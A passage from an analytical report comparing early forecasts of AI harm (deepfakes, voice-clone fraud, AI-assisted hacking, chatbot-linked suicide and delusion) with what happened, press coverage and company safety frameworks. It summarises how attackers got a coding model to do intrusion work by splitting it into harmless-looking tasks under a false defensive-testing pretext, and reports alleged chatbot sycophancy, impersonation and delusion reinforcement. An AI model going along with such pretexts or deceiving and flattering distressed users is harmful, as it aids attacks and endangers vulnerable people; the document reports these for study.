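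Two of the coding rules may have favoured political harm. When an incident involved more than two harms, the coders kept the most severe, judging severity partly by the size of the group affected, so harm to society could displace harm to one woman. When a report left the outcome unclear, they assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they assumed the decision had been wrong. The worst case for a political fake is that it deceived the public, so the coders may have recorded political damage that nobody had observed. University College London's ranking of AI crimes also tended to favour crimes that affected many people at once.

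Whenever Li and colleagues could identify the nudify tool used in a case, it ran on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. Safety tests at the companies with the most advanced models would not have stopped these tools.

### Which AI risks the news reports

The earlier studies of how journalists framed deepfakes were close readings of a limited number of articles. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) counted risks in a large sample of English-language articles on AI, published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Using GPT-4o, they identified negative effects of AI in 16,312 of the articles and summarised each effect in a sentence.

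Half of these articles discussed what Allaham and colleagues call societal risks. Economic harm appeared in 25%, and deception and manipulation, especially in politics, in 18.5%. Content safety appeared in only 8.3%, although that category combines sexual images, child abuse material, hate speech, violence and instructions for weapons. The researchers were surprised that it got so little attention, given the harm pornographic deepfakes do to victims.

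Two of the researchers coded a random sample of 1,060 effects by hand. Of these, 37 concerned political uses of AI, seven concerned sexual content and two concerned harm to children. Another 100 concerned deception and manipulation in general.

The ratio of 37 to seven is among the better measurements of the gap in press attention, because the sample was random and the two coders agreed almost perfectly. It probably overstates the gap somewhat, because each effect got only one label and a sexual deepfake could also count as a breach of privacy, defamation or discrimination. The study's examples of discrimination include AI that sexualises women in images. But even if twice as many effects concerned sexual images as were labelled that way, political uses would still lead by more than two to one. The study period included both the fake images of Taylor Swift and most of the 2024 American campaign,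 but ended more than a year before the Grok affair.

Coverage of content safety ranged from 6.2% of articles in Asia to 15.6% in the Middle East, where nearly all the articles came from Israel. In Europe, right-leaning outlets covered it in 13.5% of articles, compared with 6.9% for left-leaning ones. These differences could reflect coverage of hate speech or violence as easily as sexual images, so they are weak evidence of where intimate-image abuse gets more attention.

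In a six-country study, the same researchers applied the MIT categories to 12,385 articles. The share of articles covering malicious use ranged from 31% in the United States to nearly 39% in Australia. South African outlets gave more space to economic, social and environmental harm, which appeared in 45% of their articles. The differences between countries were statistically significant for every category except privacy and security.

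Among American outlets, those on the right mentioned malicious use most often, in 43% of their articles, followed by those on the left, in 36%. The examples that Allaham and colleagues give are nearly all political and match existing partisan disputes. Right-leaning outlets warned that the government would use AI to promote a leftist agenda and suppress conservative opinion. Left-leaning outlets warned that AI would spread extremist content and help conspiracy theorists make baseless claims of voter fraud.

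This study also puts sexual imagery in the fraud category, so it gives no separate figure for it. It does suggest that malicious use as a whole received heavy press coverage, and partisan outlets seem to have concentrated on its political forms.

### What companies and the EU treat as severe

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangers would lead them to restrict or delay a model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic used a very similar scale in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Intimate-image abuse does not reach that threshold in either framework, however many people it affects.

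The companies have a reasonable argument for leaving sexual deepfakes out of their frameworks. The frameworks cover what a new model makes possible for the first time, and people can already make sexual deepfakes with older, weaker and freely available software. Withholding a new model would not take that software away. The companies' ordinary usage policies do forbid sexual deepfakes, but they are a weaker protection. Breaking a usage policy leads to a blocked request or a closed account, while crossing a framework's threshold can hold up a release. Grok's easy editing feature, available in a very public place, led to mass abuse without any dangerous new capability.

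Developers' frameworks have not consistently favoured political dangers either. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four main risks in the first version of its framework, in December 2023, but dropped it in the April 2025 version and left political misuse to other policies. By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives political manipulation a higher place than intimate-image abuse. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and its safety chapter is for companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose systemic risk. According to CSET, the Georgetown think tank, these companies must always assess four risks:

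- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples ranging from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. The code's own list of examples ends with illegal and harmful content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, but each company decides whether its model poses a systemic risk of that kind. Every company must assess harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The 2018 forecasts focused on much the same targets: electorates and heads of state.

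The order follows from the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk, which must be specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models and able to spread at scale. In a statement included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the people who led the drafting explain that these duties fall on the providers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI's o3 at the time. The chapter does not cover a website that uses a modified copy of Stable Diffusion to digitally undress women.

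This explains why the chapter does little about nudify sites, which other EU laws cover. It is a less convincing reason to treat intimate-image abuse as optional for the large companies that the chapter does cover. xAI signed the chapter in July 2025, five months before Grok began posting millions of sexualised images. The chapter also applies to models and not to the systems built on them, while much of the harm from Grok came from how X had built it into replies.

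The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the abuse more prominence. Its discussion of malicious use starts with AI-generated content and crime, including scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, before covering influence campaigns, cyberattacks and weapons. The report describes the harms from AI-generated content and crime as well documented, though systematic data on how common and severe they are remain scarce. It describes the use of AI for manipulation as real but not yet widespread. The order of topics is not a ranking, and the experts were reviewing evidence of harm, while the companies were deciding which capabilities should stop a release. A review of evidence is more likely to include a harm that needs no advanced model.

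### How incidents get into the databases

Incident databases depend heavily on the press, though most of these comparisons treat them as records of what happened. The 869 incidents in Rao and colleagues' study rested on 4,406 media reports, which contributors had submitted and volunteer editors had reviewed. To become an entry, a harm has to pass through several of what the social amplification of risk framework calls stations: a victim has to tell someone, a journalist has to find the story worth publishing, and a contributor has to notice it. Comparing a list of risks with such a database therefore partly means comparing experts' attention with journalists' attention.

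The news studies and the databases are not independent. Allaham and colleagues drew some of the search terms for their six-country study from 2,724 articles linked to incidents in the AI Incident Database. If news coverage and the database emphasise the same harms, that agreement is weak evidence that the emphasis is right.

Press coverage affects which incidents are recorded. Li and colleagues warn that the press may over-report deepfake impersonations because they are sensational and easy to understand. It probably under-reports sexual deepfakes of people who are not well known, for the reasons that kept most school cases out of the news. Both databases also define an incident as a single event, which excludes harm that builds up over time. This definition makes entries very unequal, since a faked phone call to one company and a nudify service with thousands of victims can each count as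 one incident. Political fakes are more likely to get separate entries because each has a well-known target and a date.

Despite these problems, we can still draw some conclusions without using percentages. An entry shows that a kind of harm had happened by a certain date, so experts who left that harm out of a later list omitted something already on record.

If malicious use made up 4% of AI harm, as it does of the risks developers list, journalists would have to report it nearly seven times as readily as other harms for it to reach 22% of incidents. If it made up 17%, as it does of the risks researchers list, they would have to report it only about 1.4 times as readily, which is quite plausible given how newsworthy crime is. The developers' neglect of malicious use is therefore probably real, even allowing for the difference between counting kinds of harm and counting events, but the researchers'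 apparent neglect could easily be a product of news coverage.

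## How forecasts of voice-clone fraud, AI hacking and chatbot harm turned out

Experts had written about voice-clone fraud, AI-assisted hacking and chatbot harm by 2021, and their forecasts can now be compared with what happened. These three cases help test whether AI forecasters always worry about the wrong thing, as someone would conclude from studying only cases like political and sexual deepfakes, where the warnings and the harm differed so much.

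### Voice-clone and video-call fraud

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues predicted that criminals would use synthetic speech to impersonate people, and that a chatbot might eventually pose as somebody else in a video chat. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (Bateman 2020) describes an apparent case of voice cloning from 2019, in which criminals imitated a German chief executive on the phone and got his British subordinate to transfer $243,000. The subordinate thought he recognised his boss's slight accent.

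Bateman, then a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described ten ways that criminals could use synthetic media for financial harm. Six involved "broadcast" fakes, which spread in public. The other four involved "narrowcast" fakes, which a criminal sends privately to one person or a small group: identity theft, impostor scams, blackmail with synthetic pornography, and payment fraud by someone posing as a company executive. Bateman wrote that policymakers worried about elections had paid a lot of attention to broadcast fakes and very little to narrowcast ones. But Bateman rated the financial threat as low at the time and expected many criminals to keep using simpler tricks. A month later, Bateman warned in *Get Ready for Deepfakes to be Used in Financial Scams* (2020) that the next big financial crime might involve deepfakes.

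That crime came to light in January 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, inviting him to a group video call about confidential transactions. Prakash (2024) reports in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* that the employee set aside his initial suspicions and sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. Arup confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images.

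The fraud was less advanced than the one Bateman had imagined, in which a criminal swaps faces during a live call. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator that describes the case without naming Arup, says police believed the call was a recording made from public videos of the executive. An unexpected question might have exposed the criminals, who played the recording, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by text message.

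A study reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in early 2024, but the police, who had counted deepfake fraud separately since 2023, had received only three cases by the end of May 2024. The study may have counted something else, such as failed attempts to pass identity checks. Arup's loss of about HK$200 million made up roughly 98% of the money lost in the three police cases, so counting cases gives a very different impression of the problem from adding up losses. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* reports that the city's biggest fraud in the first nine months of 2025 cost HK$145 million and involved a deepfake of the victim's acquaintance. That was under 3% of all fraud losses in the period.

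The best official figures for 2025 come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which reported AI as a separate category for the first time. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, people filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI and reported losses of $893 million. Reported losses from all internet crime were $20.9 billion. The table compares the AI figures with the FBI's totals for the same types of crime.

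| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | Almost $13 million | 4% |
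| All types, including others | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

These figures are probably too low, because the FBI counted a complaint only if the victim mentioned AI, and a victim fooled by a cloned voice may never find out that it was cloned. The figures could also include fraud that did not involve AI, if a victim wrongly suspected it or mentioned it because a fraudster promised profits from an AI trading program. The table therefore gives the losses that victims connected with AI, which may differ from the losses that AI caused.

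Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a payment, is the category closest to the Arup case. In 2025, AI-related losses from this kind of fraud across the United States were only slightly higher than Arup's loss alone. Total losses from it rose from $1.7 billion in 2019 to $3 billion in 2025, and hardly any of the increase came from complaints that mentioned AI. Emergency calls in a relative's cloned voice, perhaps the best-known form of AI fraud, accounted for just over $5 million. Most AI-related losses came from investment fraud, which often uses fake videos of celebrities or executives to recommend a scheme.

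People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the complaints that mentioned AI but reported 39% of the losses. They also reported 37% of losses from all internet crime, so AI does not seem to have much changed which age group loses the most money.

Forecasts of voice-clone fraud did well overall. Brundage and colleagues foresaw the method, and Bateman was right that older tricks would remain more common. Experts also took the danger seriously, placing impersonation at the top of University College London's 2020 crime ranking. This counts against the idea that forecasters overlook any harm that happens to ordinary people in private.

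### AI-assisted hacking

Brundage and colleagues also predicted that AI would help attackers find software flaws, choose targets and adapt when defenders responded. They illustrated this with an invented scenario, which they did not present as a definite forecast. In it, ransomware infected hundreds of millions of devices and forced tens of millions of people to pay €300 each to unlock theirs, a total of at least €3 billion.

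No AI-driven attack on that scale is publicly known. Ransomware victims reported just over $32 million in losses to the FBI in 2025, according to PPC Land. That total is about a hundredth of the amount in the invented scenario, though it excludes unreported attacks and does not measure AI's role.

Real attackers have used AI in less spectacular ways. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attempts succeeded. The attackers divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people made a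 handful of important decisions in each campaign. The model also made mistakes, sometimes reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work.

The attack confirms part of the forecast, because AI did work that would otherwise have needed a team of skilled people. It is weaker evidence for the prediction that AI would let many new people carry out attacks, since the group was apparently already well organised. The account also comes mainly from Anthropic, which published few technical details that outsiders could check.

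In 2018, Brundage and colleagues also predicted that criminals would use AI to estimate people's wealth and pick out those most likely to pay. Hong Kong police have reported a trend that would fit this prediction. In the first seven months of 2025, losses from technology crime there rose 18% while the number of cases fell slightly, which the police attributed to criminals using AI to find richer targets (Kong, 2025). Losses from hacking rose more than elevenfold despite fewer cases. These figures are weak evidence about AI, because one or two very large thefts could produce them.

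The evidence about capability is much stronger. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The network's builders followed good security practice and did not plant a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

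Earlier in 2026, the AI Security Institute reported, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. After the December results, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten for much longer. Specialists can therefore also underestimate a dramatic danger that they are watching closely.

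However, the test measured only capability. Nobody lost money or data, because the company did not exist. The institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version of the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was trying to stop the attack and that a setup error gave the model a head start. To cause harm outside the laboratory, an attacker also needs a motive, access to a capable model and a target whose defenders fail to respond in time.

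The result still matters for forecasting, because a company that waited for a major real attack before taking precautions would be acting too late. OpenAI applies its "Critical" rating to a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Constantin reports that the institute considered its results consistent with that rating for both Astra models. But anyone comparing past forecasts with harm should record correct predictions about capability separately from correct predictions about victims.

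### Chatbots, suicide and delusion

The danger of becoming attached to a chatbot is much older than modern AI. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. In 1976 he wrote that even short contact with such a program could cause powerful delusional thinking in normal people.

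In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger and colleagues sorted 21 risks into six areas. The first was discrimination and toxic language, the fourth was malicious use, and the fifth concerned chatbots. They warned that people might overestimate a chatbot that seems human and use it in unsafe ways, and that companies or criminals could exploit users' trust to manipulate them or obtain private information. This covers much of what people now call emotional reliance, though Weidinger and colleagues emphasized misplaced confidence in the machine rather than attachment to it.

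The taxonomy also cites, as an example of bad advice, a 2020 test in which a medical chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 told a fictitious patient to kill themselves. In later lawsuits over chatbots, by contrast, the alleged harm built up over weeks or months of conversation and came partly from how supportive the chatbot seemed.

Experts had noticed this danger, but few emphasised it. In later lists, overreliance and loss of human agency together made up a small share of the risks in the MIT repository and a tiny share of those on developers' model cards. These lists are a better guide to the danger's priority than its position among the 21 risks listed by Weidinger and colleagues. They did not rank the risks, so its position does not show that they considered it minor.

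In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that lets users talk with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that the last messages had urged him to "come home". She also alleged that the chatbots had presented themselves as a real person and a licensed therapist. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

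Later suits also involved adults and delusions. In November 2025 seven more people or families sued OpenAI, four of them over suicides. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, alleged that ChatGPT had convinced him over several weeks that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, alleging that it had put children at risk.

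These are all allegations. In May 2025 a judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, but at that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would justify a claim. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others without a trial, which leaves open whether the chatbot caused the death.

Evidence from outside the lawsuits is more limited but supports some of the concern. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to agree with users, and acknowledged that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. That autumn it estimated that in a given week 0.15% of its 800 million users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or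 mania.

These estimates show how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, not how many it harms. ChatGPT has so many users that some will die by suicide whatever it writes, and others may get help because of it. A four-week study of 981 people by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that those who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Chatbots have plausibly contributed to some deaths and delusions, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

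| Harm | Early forecast | Priority | Outcome by December 2026 | Typical victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone and video-call fraud | Criminals would impersonate executives, officials and relatives | High in the 2020 crime ranking, low in Bateman's assessment | Happened, but a small share of reported fraud | Investors, older people, companies' finance staff |
| AI-assisted hacking | AI would automate attacks and make them more common | High | Capability shown, some real attacks, no known mass attack | Companies and public bodies |
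| Chatbots linked to suicide and delusion | People would trust humanlike systems too much | Low | Deaths and delusions alleged in court, number caused by chatbots unknown | Teenagers and adults in distress |

Chatbot harm most resembles sexual deepfakes, because experts identified the danger but gave it little emphasis, and the alleged victims were mostly private people. Voice-clone fraud also hurts private people, but it is a poor match because experts took it seriously from the start. Forecasters emphasised the dramatic danger of AI hacking, and so far they have been right about the technology and partly right about the harm. The three cases therefore don't all fit a pattern in which dramatic forecasts fail while neglected harms spread.

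### How surprising cases can look like a rule

Suppose forecasters assess 100 possible harms, giving 50 a high priority and 50 a low one. Forty of the high-priority harms become serious, and 40 of the low-priority harms stay minor. The forecasters have made 20 mistakes: ten false alarms and ten serious harms they underrated.

A writer looking for interesting examples will naturally choose from the 20 mistakes, because nobody is surprised when a predicted danger arrives. In each of those 20, experts had given high priority to a harm that turned out to be minor or low priority to one that turned out to be serious. The experts were right four times out of five, but readers who see only their mistakes will think that experts reliably get their priorities backwards. Adding more surprising cases strengthens that false impression.

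Social scientists warn against a similar error called selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by their outcome and then drawing conclusions about what causes that outcome. Researchers who examine only failed companies, for instance, can't learn much about why companies fail, because successful ones may have done the same things.

Brundage and colleagues' work could be used to support almost any opinion of forecasters. In one of its invented scenarios, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a government building and kills the finance minister. Nothing like that is known to have happened, so the scenario could be cited as evidence that experts are distracted by dramatic attacks on important people. The work also predicts impersonation in video chats a few pages earlier, which could just as easily be cited as evidence of their foresight.

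The mismatch between warnings about political deepfakes and the spread of sexual ones is still real, since the evidence for it does not depend on how other forecasts turned out. But the selection problem undermines any general claim about AI forecasters based on that mismatch. Fraud, hacking and chatbots are not a fair sample either, since they are well known partly because of what happened. A sample chosen this way is unlikely to include forecasts that came to nothing and were forgotten.

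### What a fair sample of forecasts would need

A fairer study would choose its forecasts before looking at the outcomes. It could include every prediction in a set of well-known reports from 2018 to 2021, or a random sample of them. Researchers would record how much priority each report gave each predicted danger, ideally without knowing what happened later, because hindsight makes a passing remark look like a clear warning. Other researchers, unaware of these priorities, would judge the outcomes.

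Researchers would also need to decide in advance what counts as a success, because most predictions, unlike the 2018 bet on a political deepfake, have no deadline or threshold. Nearly every forecast will eventually succeed if one documented case is enough, but many, including some that only described what criminals could do, will fail if success requires widespread harm. For forecasts that gave a danger a 5% chance, researchers should check whether about one in 20 came true, since a single such forecast isn't wrong just because the danger didn't appear.

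Bateman's ten scenarios do well if one known case is enough to confirm each, but far fewer would pass a test of widespread harm. All four narrowcast scenarios have now appeared at least in reports to the authorities. Criminals in Hong Kong used face-swapping software to apply for loans under stolen identities, American families reported emergency calls in cloned voices, Indian authorities received reports of blackmail with deepfakes in 2020, and the Arup case involved payment fraud. There is less evidence for the six broadcast scenarios. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down American share prices, which resembles Bateman's market crash scenario on a very small scale.

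Comparing the size of different harms is harder. Fraud losses can be measured in dollars, but a suicide, a stolen database and a fake nude of a schoolgirl have no common unit. Researchers could separately compare how many people each harm affects and how severely it affects each person. They would also have to allow for differences in reporting, since a company that loses $25 million is much more likely to call the police than an ashamed teenager is.

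A sample drawn only from forecasts would still leave out harms that nobody predicted. To find those, researchers would have to select serious incidents at random and search earlier reports for any warning of each one. They would need many reports by different groups, because experts who attend the same workshops and cite one another tend to repeat the same mistake, and those repetitions should not be counted as independent failures.

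## Which explanation fits the cases

The deepfake cases can't show how AI forecasters behave in general, but the gap between the warnings and the harm still needs an explanation. It has two parts. Sexual deepfakes spread much further than deceptive political ones, yet experts and journalists worried more about politics. There are four main explanations:

- Social amplification: vivid events with public victims pass easily through media and institutions.
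- Gender and power: institutions discount harm to women and girls.
- Demand and cost: people misuse a new tool when they already have a motive and the tool makes acting on it cheap.
- Reasonable priorities: security experts sensibly concentrated on threats to states.

Demand and cost mainly explains the harm and the others mainly explain the attention, so more than one can be right.

### Vivid events with public victims

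Newspapers can show readers a fake of a president but not a fake nude of a schoolgirl. If each of SARF's amplification stations gives the political story a small advantage like this, that story can end up with much more attention.

Kasperson and colleagues developed SARF long before deepfakes existed. In *Don't Panic Yet* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay give the fullest account of how alarm about AI and elections grew. They see this alarm as part of a recurring cycle of panics about new technology. Technology companies attract investors and customers when people believe their products are powerful, even dangerously so. Computer scientists became the leading voices on social effects they were not best placed to judge. Bold claims win coverage and funding, and politicians want to be seen doing something.

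Simon and Altay also give two reasons that are more sympathetic. Some people called for early action because a technology is easier to shape before it becomes entrenched. Others had watched people use digital tools against democracy in their own countries.

In about 1,500 English-language news sources, the share of stories containing the words "AI", "elections" and "threat" rose from 2022 and had fallen again by May 2025. This is only weak evidence of a panic, because coverage of AI in general also soared after ChatGPT appeared, and 2024 had an unusually large number of elections. Simon and Altay warn that the focus on elections can divert attention from other harms, first among their examples the harassment of women, including with fake nudes.

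### Harm to women and girls

Feminist scholars of law and media, including Danielle Citron, Clare McGlynn, Jacquelyn Burkell and Chandell Gosse, see sexual deepfakes as a new form of an old abuse. Citron calls them a violation of sexual privacy, the right to control how others see and portray one's body. Burkell and Gosse argue that treating each case as an individual injury hides the tolerance of misogyny that makes the fakes effective. A fake nude can damage a woman's career because people judge women's sexuality harshly, and on this view the same prejudice makes institutions slow to respond.

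Mahr, who brings these arguments together, objects to explaining the abuse by surface factors such as how visible a woman is or how many photos of her are online. Those factors may determine which woman an abuser picks, but they don't explain why abusers target women.

There is strong evidence that abusers target women. EDMO notes that many nudify apps don't work on pictures of men. *Who Are the Targets of Deepfakes?* (Öhman, 2025) questions the methods behind the well-known counts of pornographic deepfakes, partly because Deeptrace identified victims by running name-recognition software on web addresses. But the American Sunlight Project searched for named legislators and also found that almost all the victims were women. It is harder to show that institutions neglected the abuse because its victims were women.

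### An experiment on perceived harm

In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (2025), Eaton, Scott and colleagues tested whether a victim's gender and race affect how much harm other people see. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant saw one AI-generated nude of a fictional man or woman who was Black, East Asian or white. The researchers asked participants to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photo of this person from social media, used an app to remove the clothes and posted the result. Participants then rated harm and blame on a scale from 1 to 5.

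| Average harm rating | Creating the image | Sharing the image |
|---|---|---|
| Female victims | 4.17 | 4.22 |
| Male victims | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| Ratings by women | 4.23 | 4.28 |
| Ratings by men | 3.98 | 4.01 |
| Ratings by Americans | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| Ratings by Britons | 4.17 | 4.23 |
| Ratings by Australians | 4.19 | 4.22 |

Participants judged female victims more harmed than male ones. The difference was statistically significant but small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied). Eaton and colleagues had also predicted that people would blame female victims more, but found no significant difference. The victim's race made no difference overall, but American participants saw less harm in creating a fake of the Black woman (3.78) than of the East Asian woman (4.05) or the white woman (4.11).

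These results contradict the simplest version of the gender explanation, that people take the same injury less seriously when it happens to a woman. Eaton and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that people play down men's suffering. Average ratings were around 4 out of 5, so the public does not seem to have thought the abuse trivial, at least by the time of the experiment in November 2024.

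A narrower version of this explanation, based on the gender of the people judging the harm, fits better. Men saw less harm than women did, whatever the victim's gender, and this gap was nearly twice as large as the one between female and male victims. If most of the people who set priorities in security and policing are men, they could also see less harm. But the gap between men and women was only a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is too small to explain years of neglect.

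The experiment also did not test the main claim of the gender explanation. Feminist scholars argue that institutions rank the sexual abuse of women below threats to states and to public truth, but participants did not have to compare a fake nude with a fake speech. They could rate the abuse highly without rating anything else lower, while editors and police chiefs have limited space and staff and must choose what to prioritize.

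### Existing motives and cheap tools

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that political misinformation depends on people who want to believe it, so making it easier to produce changes little. Fear of faked pictures is much older than AI. In 1912 the US Congress considered a bill to criminalize editing a photo without the subject's consent, but the Senate never passed it.

Who Targets Me's *Why didn't AI 'happen' in 2024's elections?* blames the failed predictions on political experts who didn't understand the technology and technologists who didn't understand campaigns. The technologists overlooked that campaigns fear for their reputations, that a damaging lie is hard to invent and that most voters are hard to persuade. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the fake Biden phone call took a New Orleans street magician 20 minutes and $1 to make, yet it stood out partly because it wasn't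 repeated. Such a low cost can't have deterred imitators, though the fine may have.

Sexual deepfakes met a different kind of demand, from the many people who already wanted such images and lacked only the skill or money to make them. Fraudsters also had a motive. Kapoor and Narayanan note that better video could make a scam more convincing, whereas partisans will often accept a crude fake.

This explanation did less well in 2026. Who Targets Me had written that professionals don't make fake material about opponents, but party committees and a Senate candidate later did. The reasoning also becomes circular if heavy use of a tool proves there was demand and light use proves there was none, so demand has to be measured before the tool arrives. That was possible for sexual deepfakes, because people had been making crude fake nudes with ordinary photo software for years. But attack ads were just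 as old and common, so a forecaster who started from demand could have predicted AI attack ads too.

### Reasonable priorities

Someone who works on national security has a duty to ask about threats to the nation, and other specialists can study sexual abuse. A rare disaster may also deserve more attention than a frequent smaller harm. One way to compare them is by expected harm:

expected harm = probability × number of people affected × harm to each person

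UNICEF estimated that sexual deepfakes had affected 1.2 million children in 11 countries in one year. If political deepfakes had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, the disaster would have to hurt 120 million people equally badly to match that expected harm. A war could do that much harm, but a fake that swung one close election almost certainly could not, since most voters would suffer far less than a child whose classmates pass round a fake nude of her.

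Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* calls the alarm before the 2024 vote premature, but says it is just as hasty to conclude from so little data that AI didn't matter. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* likewise argues that a quiet year does not mean the threat has gone.

This is a good defence of forecasters who stated how likely they thought a disaster was and revised the figure as elections passed, but few forecasters did either. Without a stated probability, nobody can tell whether a forecaster weighed a rare disaster against a common harm or never considered the common harm.

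### What each explanation predicts

| Case | Social amplification | Gender and power | Demand and cost | Reasonable priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Alarm continues after quiet elections: **holds** | Warnings leave out sexual fakes of women candidates: **mostly holds** | Few deceptive fakes, with little effect: **holds for 2024, partly for 2026** | Experts state odds and revise them: **mostly fails** |
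| Nudify tools | Little notice until the images become public: **holds** | Authorities dismiss complaints: **partly holds** | Rapid growth once tools are cheap: **holds** | Security experts leave them to other specialists: **holds at first** |
| Famous victims | Fame brings quick attention: **partly holds** | Even famous women get little help: **partly holds** | Abuse spreads from stars to acquaintances as costs fall: **probably holds** | Experts treat sexual fakes of politicians as a security problem: **mostly fails** |
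| Laws | Election deepfakes get more laws: **fails** | Sexual deepfakes get fewer laws: **fails** | No prediction | Legislators act on both: **holds** |
| Fraud | Private victims get little notice: **fails** | Fraud gets more notice than sexual abuse: **holds** | AI is added to old scams: **holds** | Crime specialists take it seriously: **holds** |

The cases on which the explanations disagree are more useful than a tally of the results. A tally would be misleading, because it is easy to fit a prediction to a known outcome.

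### Women politicians

Sexual deepfakes of women politicians are a problem for two of the explanations. If a victim's status determined how much attention a fake received, fakes of these women would have received plenty. If experts were simply protecting the state, they would have studied abuse that can drive elected women out of office. The European Parliament's *Women in the age of AI-enabled disinformation* (2026) points out that authoritarian governments have strategic reasons to suppress women, which makes such abuse a security matter by conventional standards.

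The gender explanation predicts this neglect, but so does the fact that few people came across the images. In 2023 Öhman collected videos labelled as deepfakes from YouTube and TikTok, which both ban nudity. Of those that used a real person's face or voice, 89% on YouTube and 72% on TikTok showed men. Only six TikTok videos and no YouTube videos showed a woman politician. Together the videos had more than a billion views, compared with about 303 million for the ten biggest sexual deepfake sites, according to an industry count that Öhman cites. Someone who knew deepfakes only from these platforms would have seen many male politicians and film stars, and hardly any of the abuse.

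Visibility also helps explain an exception. *Fact check* (Wesolowski and Ali, 2026) reports that the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, spoke out in May 2026 after a sexualised fake of her went viral. The public had already seen the image, and she had the means to publicise her complaint.

But low visibility is a poor excuse for researchers, whose job includes finding what the public can't see. *Gendered disinformation as violence* (2025) cites a 2021 study that found disinformation campaigns on Facebook targeted Annalena Baerbock, the only woman running for German chancellor, more often than her male rivals. Anyone studying election deepfakes after that had good reason to ask how people might use them against women. Few did, which suggests that the sexual form of these attacks made them seem nonpolitical.

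### Security researchers and the home

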